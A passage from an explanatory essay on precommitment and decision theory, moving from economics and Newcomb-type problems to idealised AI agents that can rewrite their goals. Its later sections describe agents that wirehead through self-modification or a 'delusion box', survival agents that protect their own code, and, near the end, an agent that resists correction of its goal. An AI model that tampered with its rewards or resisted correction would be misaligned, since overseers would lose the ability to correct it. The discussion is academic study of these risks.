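Telling the three types apart takes data on both choices and valuations, because the naive and sophisticated types make the same final choice, and the naive and resolute types give the same valuation. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected both. They classified very few subjects as sophisticated and most as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. Only the sophisticated type pays for binding, so if most people are like these subjects, demand for it would be low no matter how common inconsistency was.

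But the proportions seem to depend on the problem. In Georgalos (2016), subjects chose investments without knowing the odds, as in the Ellsberg urn. Half of them made choices compatible with ordinary Bayesian updating. Among those who were not neutral towards unknown odds, most were sophisticated and few were naive or resolute. Unknown odds may make people think harder about what they will do later, or the two experiments may classify similar behaviour differently.

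Some people carry out a plan under risk with nothing to hold them to it, at least in a laboratory with small stakes. This bears on one doubt about resolute choice, that nobody could manage it. However, these people may not be acting against their preferences. Machina's agent, who still prefers to gamble after the draw, gives the same valuation and makes the same choice as a resolute agent, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart from valuations and choices alone. Knowing how many people keep to their plans would also not settle whether a rational agent should.

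## Agents whose choices others predict or respond to

A firm has a market to itself and earns 10. If a rival enters, the firm can accommodate it and earn 4, or start a price war and earn 2. The rival earns nothing if it stays out, gains 3 if the firm accommodates it, and loses 3 in a price war.

```
RIVAL           INCUMBENT            INCUMBENT GETS    RIVAL GETS

stay out  -------------------------       10                0

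enter  -------  accommodate  ------        4                3
          \
           ---  fight  ------------        2               −3
```

The incumbent would like to scare the rival off by threatening a price war. But the rival can work out that once it enters, the incumbent will accommodate it, because accommodating earns the incumbent 4 and fighting earns it 2. So the rival enters. If the incumbent signed a contract that forced it to fight, the rival would stay out and the incumbent would earn 10 instead of 4. The contract is therefore worth 6 to the incumbent, although it never has to fight.

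The incumbent prefers a payoff of 10 to 4 and 4 to 2 at every date. It still gains from binding itself, because removing its option to accommodate changes what the rival does. The proof that binding has no value does not apply, because it assumes that the world does not react to the agent's dispositions.

A visible change of taste would also be worth 6. Suppose the incumbent comes to value a price war at 5, so it prefers fighting to accommodating. The rival stays out, and because there is no war, the new taste does no harm by the incumbent's original preferences. But too strong a taste would backfire. If the incumbent valued a price war at 12, it would rather fight than keep its monopoly, and would have a reason to hide its taste and lure the rival in.

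Whether binding works depends on what the rival knows and when.

| Circumstances of the contract to fight | What happens | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The rival sees it before deciding, and nobody can cancel it | the rival stays out | +6 |
| The rival does not see it | the rival enters and they fight | −2 |
| The incumbent can cancel it freely, and the rival knows this | the rival enters and the incumbent accommodates it | 0 |
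| The rival has already entered | they fight | −2 |

The contract can deter the rival without making a fight certain, because the rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above one half. If the rival misses news of the binding contract and enters with probability q, the incumbent's expected payoff is 10 − 8q, which is more than 4 as long as q is below 3/4. But the rival can use the same tactic. If it visibly commits itself to entering before the incumbent signs anything, the incumbent can only choose between payoffs of 4 and 2, and a contract to fight would reduce its payoff by 2.

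### Managers and governments

The owners of a firm can change how it behaves by hiring a manager with different goals. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed why owners who care only about profit might want a manager who also cares about sales.

Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and each unit earns 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. If one owner publicly tells its manager to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit sold, that manager produces 6 units. The other firm cuts its output to 3, and the first firm's profit rises to 18.

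The other owner can do the same. If each chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, both set it at 2.4 per unit, and each firm produces 4.8 units and earns only 11.52. Each owner gains by changing its manager's goals, but both would do better if neither could. The direction of the change depends on how the firms compete. If they sell similar products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who is less eager for sales, because a higher price at one firm encourages the other to raise its price too.

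Governments face a similar problem when people act on what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied a policymaker with a fixed goal that everyone agrees on and full knowledge of how its policies work. They found that choosing the best policy for the current situation at each date generally fails to produce the best result overall.

In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

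Kydland and Prescott show the problem in a two-period model where the government judges its second-period policy by the value of the result to society. A government that waits until the second period to choose treats what people did in the first as fixed, while one that can commit at the start also considers how its policy will affect what they do in the first.

```
waiting:     effect of π₂ on S, with x₁ fixed  =  0

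committing:  effect of π₂ on S, with x₁ fixed
             + (effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)  =  0
```

The two conditions agree only if people's earlier behaviour does not depend on the later policy, or if changes in that behaviour make no difference to society. Otherwise, the government has a reason to bind itself.

Their main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. In an invented example, the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and society's loss is inflation squared plus four times unemployment.

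| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |

The government does best to set inflation at 2%, whatever people expect. People foresee this and expect 2%, so society ends up with a loss of 24. A government that could bind itself to 0% would reduce the loss to 20 without raising unemployment. It could also visibly and irrevocably hand the decision to an official who cared only about inflation.

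Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is best at each date given that later policies will be chosen in the same way. A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself follows this policy, which produces the loss of 24 in the example. The loss occurs because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affected people earlier. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker is not short-sighted, and they add that the problem arises even if people can predict policy only in part. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds the result surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where no interests conflict.

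The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite its goals would usually want to keep them, but might want to change them in some strategic situations. Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate his point with a blackmailer who can credibly threaten an agent with great harm unless it hands over resources. The agent might benefit from making itself intrinsically dislike giving in, provided the blackmailer can observe the change. A blackmailer who expects a refusal has less reason to make the threat. If the blackmailer makes the threat anyway, the new dislike may harm the agent far more than losing the resources would have.

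### Predictors

Someone who can predict an agent's choice does not need to see a contract or a new manager. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, an example named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

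Suppose the driver takes him only if she thinks he will pay. If he would pay, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If he would not pay, it is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. So before she decides, a device that would force him to pay is worth $979,010 to him. Once he reaches the city, paying her costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act would cause. A hitchhiker who follows this theory and is offered a ride out of the desert in return for payment in the city will keep his money once he arrives. If he foresees this, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert.

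Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a prediction but no promise. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already prepared the opaque box and left. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

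Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) expresses the difference between the two theories as a difference in one probability. Let s be the contents of the box and a the agent's act.

```
evidential value of a  =  sum over s of  P(s | a) × payoff from a if s
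causal value of a      =  sum over s of  P(s)     × payoff from a if s
```

For the evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The causal agent uses the same P(s) for both acts, because the act can't change what is already in the box. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so this agent takes both and usually gets only $1,000.

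The causal agent's preference for money stays the same, but its attitude to binding itself therefore changes once the prediction is made. Before the prediction, a device that would make it take one box is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to it, because the device would cause the predictor to expect one box. After the prediction, it would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the same device.

A causal agent has no reason to bind itself merely because an act is correlated with an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A causal agent that enjoys smoking would reject an offer to bind itself not to smoke, even long before any cancer appeared, because accepting would not remove the lesion and the agent would lose the pleasure of smoking.

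With these payoffs, people who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are fairly common, since spouses try to predict each other's faithfulness and employers try to predict whether their workers are trustworthy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the predictor only has to base her prediction on an analysis of how the agent decides. She does not have to think like the agent herself.

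### What a causal agent would change itself into

Binding itself to take one box helps an agent that follows causal decision theory only in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can rewrite its decision rule, it can prepare for all the predictors it might meet later. Soares and Fallenstein ask which rule it would choose in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

They imagine an agent that will face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can modify itself before being copied, and each copy can also modify itself afterwards.

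Before the copying, the agent wants to become a cooperator because its copy will inherit the change. Both will then cooperate, and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, neither copy will want to change later. Each reasons that its own change would not affect the other, and that cooperating would leave it with 1 less whatever the other does. The agent's goals stay the same throughout, but the change is worth 1 before the copying, when it affects both copies, and −1 afterwards, when it affects only one.

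Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent would modify itself to act, from then on, in whatever way would have had the best effects if chosen at the time of the change. The new rule does well when predictions depend on the agent as it is after the change, but it doesn't help with predictions made before the change or based on information from before it.

Their example is a researcher who has obtained the original code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. She can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can modify itself before she decides, but she studies the original code to predict what it will do, including whether it will modify itself.

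If an agent would make itself refuse to pay, the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that changing itself now has no effect on the old code she already has. If that code would lead her to release the virus, the agent would rather be able to pay $100 million than be forced to lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the modification. The incumbent in the entry game doesn't have this problem, because its rival reads the contract itself rather than a record of the firm from the year before.

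Some philosophers who defend causal decision theory, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to change its own rule in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that tells people to stop using it as soon as possible is unlikely to be the right account of rational choice.

An agent can plan carefully and still want to bind its future self. Everitt and colleagues make their agents time-consistent, in their sense, by giving them a fixed lifetime and having them evaluate each act based on what they will do next. Such an agent always does what it planned. A causal hitchhiker who planned this way would correctly foresee that he will not pay, carry out that plan if he got the chance, and still want to be forced to pay. According to Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, some versions of causal decision theory also allow an agent to choose a plan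 that it cannot then rationally carry out, even if its basic desires are stable and it learns nothing relevant in the meantime.

### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays after getting a ride, the person who pays in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* gets nothing. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

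Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

```
½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100  =  $4,950
```

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply loses $100. Nesov excludes the usual reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, nothing else will happen differently as a result of your choice, and you are not to console yourself with parallel worlds in which the coin landed heads.

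This preference reversal occurs at a point the agent's plan can reach, even though the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly. The proof does not rule it out, because it assumes that what the agent does after tails cannot affect what it gets after heads. A causal agent that heard about the game before Omega made its prediction would give up as much as $4,950 to bind itself to pay. After tails, it would pay up to $100 to get free. Nesov suggests binding yourself by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse. But in his story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign one.

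According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory should refuse to pay. If Omega came back regularly, however, a causal agent would probably pay, because paying now could improve its chance of winning $10,000 next time.

One reader of Nesov's post proposed a more ordinary version. Two tickets remain in a lottery, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Many people would pay him. But other readers pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob and may want similar favours from him, so the case does not show that you should pay a stranger who will never return.

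In a symmetrical version of Nesov's problem, people who pay gain every time, not just on average. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay leave with $9,900, and people who always refuse leave with nothing. A critic can reply that you may be able to infer from your decision what you would have done had the coin landed the other way. Paying is then evidence that you will receive the $10,000, whereas in Nesov's version you receive nothing after tails.

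### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which aims to describe an agent that always acts as it would have bound itself to act. Such an agent would not need to bind itself in these problems. Soares and Fallenstein divide the theory into two ideas.

One view is that the agent should choose a whole policy and then apply it to what it has seen. It compares "pay after tails" with "refuse after tails" using the odds from before the toss. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays. It uses the fact that the coin landed tails to determine which part of its policy to follow, but not to choose a different policy.

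The other idea is about what the agent imagines changing when it compares policies. A causal agent imagines its own body doing something different while every earlier prediction stays the same. An updateless agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different answer wherever anybody runs or simulates it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing whole policies is not enough by itself. A causal agent that did so would still give in to the researcher who had its old code.

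Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6288 and 1048 correctly, both show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. In their preferred version, the agent chooses a policy instead of a single act.

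The table shows what different agents can expect in four problems, using the payoffs given above. The causal agent in the middle column can change its rule before the other side makes its prediction, but in the last row the researcher already has the agent's old code.

| Problem | Causal agent | Causal agent that can change its rule | Functional or updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,990 |
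| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Researcher with old code | −$100 million | −$100 million | $0 |

Functional decision theory gives its strangest advice when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing both full. Causal and evidential agents who saw the million would both take the extra $1,000, so they almost always find the large box empty. A functional agent would leave the $1,000, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, a procedure that leaves it earns about $990,000 on average and one that takes it earns about $11,000.

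Yudkowsky and Soares note that the transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In both, the other party provides something worth $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. People who think the hitchhiker should pay but that everyone should take both transparent boxes may be responding to how the stories are told, since betraying someone who saved your life seems wrong in a way that taking an extra $1,000 does not.

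This agent resembles the resolute agent but does not need to have made a plan. It can meet Omega for the first time after the toss and work out what it would have wanted before it. Like Machina's agent in the Allais tree, it gives weight to a branch that did not occur, so it is not a consequentialist in decision trees.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional agents have no need for binding commitments. That is plausible when the other side can predict them, but it doesn't follow when it can't. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game is a functional agent, and its rival has no insight into how it decides and assumes that it will accommodate. A secret policy of fighting would not deter the rival, so the incumbent does best to accommodate and earn 4. A public contract to fight would still be worth 6 to the incumbent, partly because the rival could read it without knowing how the incumbent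 decides.

They also claim too much when they extend the theory to an agent's dealings with its later selves. In their example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. They say that a causal agent will always stay at home, since it doesn't think going today is necessary or sufficient to make its later selves go. A functional agent goes, because it expects to make the same decision next week. But if fitness takes 30 visits and there are exactly 30 days to make them, a causal agent that had made 29 would go on the last day to secure the $1,000,000. Working backwards, it would see that each earlier visit also mattered and make them all. Their claim is more convincing if there is no last day, or if no single visit ever decides whether the agent gets fit.

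### Paying when it can no longer help

The main objection to these theories is that they require an agent to do something harmful even when it knows that the harm will bring it no benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a case of blackmail. A blackmailer can run a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to her and to the agent unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but for people who would refuse, her prediction is wrong 0.09% of the time.

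A policy of paying loses $1,000, because the blackmailer always goes ahead. A policy of refusing loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses. It refuses even after it receives the blackmailer's letter, when it knows that she has made one of her rare mistakes and that it will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. It would pay if she made such mistakes more than 0.1% of the time.

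In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill it if it takes that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent that would take it even after seeing a bomb will almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this is plainly the wrong choice for an agent that can see the bomb.

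Defenders answer that the example shows only the one unlucky case, and that the policy is good because nearly everyone who follows it takes the left box safely and keeps the $100. A critic can agree and still object that the agent in front of the bomb knows it is in the unlucky case and is not choosing for those who take the box safely.

Many critics therefore argue that it may be best to be, or to build, an agent that pays Omega, yet still irrational to pay when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had, which achieves the same thing without the trouble and expense of binding. This reply assumes that others would have predicted the act whether or not one had bound oneself. Both sides agree that the policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss and that the payment loses $100 after it.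 They disagree partly about whether "rational" applies to the policy or to the payment.

### Rewards for the other kind of agent

Another criticism is that these examples are chosen to suit the theory. A reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so you should want to be someone who refuses if p is above about 33%.

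Defenders reply that Omega actually appears in Nesov's story, while nobody has any reason to expect No-mega. But an updateless agent is not supposed to revise its policy after seeing Omega, so it needs the odds from before the meeting. One reader answers that even those odds favour paying, because meeting Omega is more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega also watches, and some third being might just as easily reward the opposite choice.

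The same worry applies to the coin. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one half comes from, since the agent first hears of the coin when Omega describes it. If Omega had used the billionth digit of π instead, the agent would give even odds to the digit being odd or even only until it calculated the digit. To choose a policy, the agent has to decide which past or imagined state of ignorance to reason from, and that decision can change which policy it chooses.

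Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could always reward agents for following a rival theory. They claim only that theirs, functional decision theory, does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on why. They have no exact definition of fairness. If someone copies an agent that follows functional decision theory and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

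In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks the theory does badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the man follows it too, he has children, because if the theory recommended against having them, his father would probably not have had him. A man with the same father who follows causal decision theory has no children and lives happily.

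*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* replies that the case is unfair and proposes that each man's father should follow the same theory as his son. Functional fathers then have children and causal fathers do not, so the functional agent has a miserable life and the causal agent is never born. The man ranks a miserable life above never being born, so by his ranking the functional agent does better. The reply works only if we count people who were never born, because among those alive to make the choice, the causal agent still does better by having no children.

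Others object that a functional agent acts as if it could control mathematics or the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal agents have a similar problem. In a deterministic world, only one act was ever possible, so a causal agent that imagines doing something else is also imagining the impossible.

Proponents of functional decision theory concede that it has a gap which causal decision theory does not. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for finding out what else would be different if a decision procedure gave a different answer. The answer is clear for two calculators doing the same sum. It is less clear when a driver judges from a hitchhiker's face whether he will pay her once they reach the city. Her guess may depend on how he will decide, or only on whether he looks honest. If it depends only on his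 looks, being disposed to pay will not get him a ride, and an agent following functional decision theory has no established way to tell which it depends on.

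## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function

An agent may be able to rewrite its goals even when nobody is there to predict or respond to the change. Omohundro expects it to keep them because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its later self still works towards them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems about idealised agents and found that it holds for some agents, while others will rewrite their goals at the first opportunity.

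### Three ways to value a rewrite

In one model of self-modification, an agent chooses at each step both its move in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. It then observes the world's response. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later self follows the best policy for that function. The two versions allow almost the same changes, because any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the latest move is the one the policy prescribes.

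An agent rewrites its policy only when it replaces the whole rule for choosing actions. Learning from experience does not count, because a policy already covers every possible history. An agent that plays differently after losing ten games may still be following the policy it started with.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps geometrically by a factor γ. It can change itself in any way at any step, and the act of changing does not reduce its utility. Real machines would have much less freedom, but an agent that rejects every harmful change when all changes are available will also do so when only a few are.

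Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in how they value a move combined with a rewrite. Below, h′ is the history after the next percept, u_t is the agent's current utility function, u_(t+1) is its utility function at the next step, and V is the value of everything that follows.

```
                 VALUE OF AN ACTION          WHO CHOOSES THE LATER MOVES

hedonistic:      E[ u_(t+1)(h′) + γV(h′) ]   the present policy
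ignorant:        E[ u_t(h′) + γV(h′) ]       the present policy
realistic:       E[ u_t(h′) + γV(h′) ]       the policy it installs
```

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent judges every future moment by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy even if it rewrites itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a rewrite will change its behaviour.

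Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program, which rewards it for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a constant stream is worth ten times its value per move. By the original utility function, honest play earns 0.5 per move in this example, and play after the rewrite earns 0.1, because the new function gives every move the same value. The values in the table start from the next move, since the current one can be the same either way.

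| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | keeps its goal |

By the original goal, the rewrite is really worth 1 in every row.

By Theorem 14, rewriting is always among a hedonistic agent's best options, because setting its utility to 1 for ever gives it a value of 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can achieve (10 in the example). The agent would still rewrite if it knew how badly it would play afterwards, because its new utility function assigns 1 to bad play too. Everitt and colleagues think the worst outcome is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its easy utility, since such an agent could be hard to stop. The rewritten agent might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

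Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in one rewrite, because it expects the same moves, percepts and utilities from both. It has no reason to seek or avoid changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Even an agent that knows a great deal about its own code can make this mistake if its value function ignores how a rewrite would affect its later moves.

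### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal. Whatever the agent then observes, and however it has modified itself, its next action is as good, judged by its original utility function, as the action its first policy would have chosen. The proof works forward one step at a time.

1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
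2. Suppose the policy in force at step t also acts optimally by the original utility function, and that it installs some successor.
3. Suppose the successor would act badly after some percept. The agent could have made the same move in the world and installed its first policy instead. That policy would do at least as well after every percept, and strictly better after this one.
4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, and these probabilities do not depend on which successor it installs. So installing the first policy would have had a higher expected value.
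5. But then the policy at step t did not act optimally, which contradicts the second step. So the successor must act optimally, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

The agent may still change itself without losing expected utility. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed "Gödel machine" changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Designers therefore don't need to penalize self-modification in the utility function, and a blanket penalty would rule out useful changes. The modified agent may also have bad plans for situations it will never reach, just as the definition of time consistency covers only the nodes a plan can reach.

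Theorem 16 is stronger than the result Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard showed only that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. To conclude that the agent won't modify itself, he had to assume that it makes only changes that are strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. For the ignorant chess player, keeping its goal and rewriting it are both optimal.

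### What the proof needs

The third and fourth steps of the proof assume that whatever is better by the agent's values at the next time step is also better by its values now. Geometric discounting guarantees this. A realistic agent that discounted hyperbolically would rewrite its own discounting, as in the Monday example, but this is an inference from the proof, since Everitt and colleagues consider only geometric discounting. The proof also seems to work for any discount weights fixed in advance to calendar dates, whenever an optimal policy exists.

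The proof also requires that the agent's percepts do not depend on how it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are reasonably secure. To see what happens without it, suppose a spectator offers the chess agent the full reward of 1 for each of its next ten moves if it replaces itself with a program that always plays the same way and earns 0.1 a move after that. Accepting is worth

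```
10 × (1 − 0.9^10)  +  0.9^10 × 1  =  6.5 + 0.3  =  6.9   (before rounding, 6.86)
```

and refusing is worth 5, so a realistic agent accepts. Once the payments stop, a policy worth 1 is in charge where the original policy would have been worth 5. Theorem 16 rules this out, but only because it rules out such offers. This too is an inference from the proof. The example is a variant of LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, in which an agent can get more reward than it could get in any other way by making itself unable to act, apart from some default action. A utility maximiser takes that deal, and does very badly if it was wrong about the reward. A visible change of goals that deters a blackmailer breaks the same assumption.

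The fourth step also depends on the agent giving every percept a nonzero probability. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that Theorem 16 holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, and not after every sequence of percepts. But both papers assume that no percept has probability zero, so every finite sequence has a positive probability, and a result that holds with probability 1 must hold after all of them. The objection does apply to an agent that considers some event impossible, because that agent has no reason to install a successor that could cope with the event.

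### When small errors are allowed to grow

The remaining assumption is that the agent optimises exactly. Tětek and colleagues proved what can happen when it does not. They start with an agent whose first action, including its choice of successor, is within ε of the best available. At step t, its average loss compared with putting its first policy back in charge satisfies

```
average loss at step t  ≤  min( ε / γ^(t−1),  1/(1 − γ) )
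```

The bound grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. When the agent makes its first choice, it multiplies a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so an agent that tolerates a small error now can tolerate a much larger one later. For example, if the chess agent tolerates an error of 0.01 at its first choice, it can tolerate a loss of up to 0.01/γ^(t−1) at step t.

| Move | Largest average loss from that move on |
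|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 5 |

The agent could install a series of successors that play well for 59 moves and then earn nothing, so by move 60 it may have lost everything that honest play could have earned it from then on. Discounted to the start, that loss is only 0.9^59 × 5, or just under 0.01. Tětek and colleagues use a similar series of policies to prove that the worst case comes within a factor of γ of their bound. The bound also holds only on average, so the loss could be total much sooner after a sufficiently improbable percept.

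For an agent that cares only about discounted utility, the loss is small, never more than ε when measured from the start. The loss matters to people who care just as much about move 60 as about move 1, and who gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. It is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline this way.

Their contrast with agents that cannot rewrite themselves also depends on assuming that an agent with a fixed policy stays within ε of the best at every step, not only at the start. Yet a fixed policy could include a plan to play well for 59 moves and then stop trying. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can replace whatever skill was keeping its errors small. Knowing about its own errors might not help, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

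Imperfect knowledge does not lead to the same decline. If an agent optimises exactly but its utility function or beliefs are slightly wrong, the mistake does not grow, because the agent chooses successors that are optimal by the same mistaken standards. The table gives the bounds proved by Tětek and colleagues, with figures for an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, where the maximum possible utility is 10.

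| What is slightly wrong | Largest loss at any step | With an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of each step, by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probability of any event at the next step, by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

A loss that stays constant can still be large. Tětek and colleagues also bound the loss for an agent that discounts the future too steeply. If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99, their upper bound on the loss is about 87 out of a possible 100, because the agent may give up almost everything after the first few steps. The same bound applies if the agent can rewrite itself.

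### Changing the evidence instead of the goal

A realistic agent that protects its utility function may still defeat its designer's purpose. The chess agent's original goal is to receive high rewards. The realistic agent assigns a value of only 1 to rewriting that goal, but if it could make the chess program give a reward of 1 on every move regardless of the game, it would assign a value of 10 to doing so. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover this case, because the agent's utility function stays the same and only the percepts change.

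Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied this possibility by giving idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its percepts before it receives them. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box, and may do so at lower probabilities. For the chess agent, which earns 0.5 per move, this threshold is 2/3.

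Agents that want to reach a particular observation, or to predict their observations correctly, also use the box. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent and found one exception, the agent that seeks knowledge. It would learn nothing from percepts it had written itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

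They then let the world overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now gets full reward for as long as its code is unchanged. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its code. A survival agent can become very timid. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

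### The agent that resists correction

Theorem 16 is good news only if the agent's original goal was a good one. A realistic agent protects a bad goal just as carefully, and its reason for not changing its own goal is also a reason to stop other people from changing it.

A reader of Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, an earlier forum post that compared similar agents, proposed a small game that shows this. An agent chooses A or B twice, and between the two choices a program predictably changes the agent's utility function.

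| Choices | Value by the original goal | Value by the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
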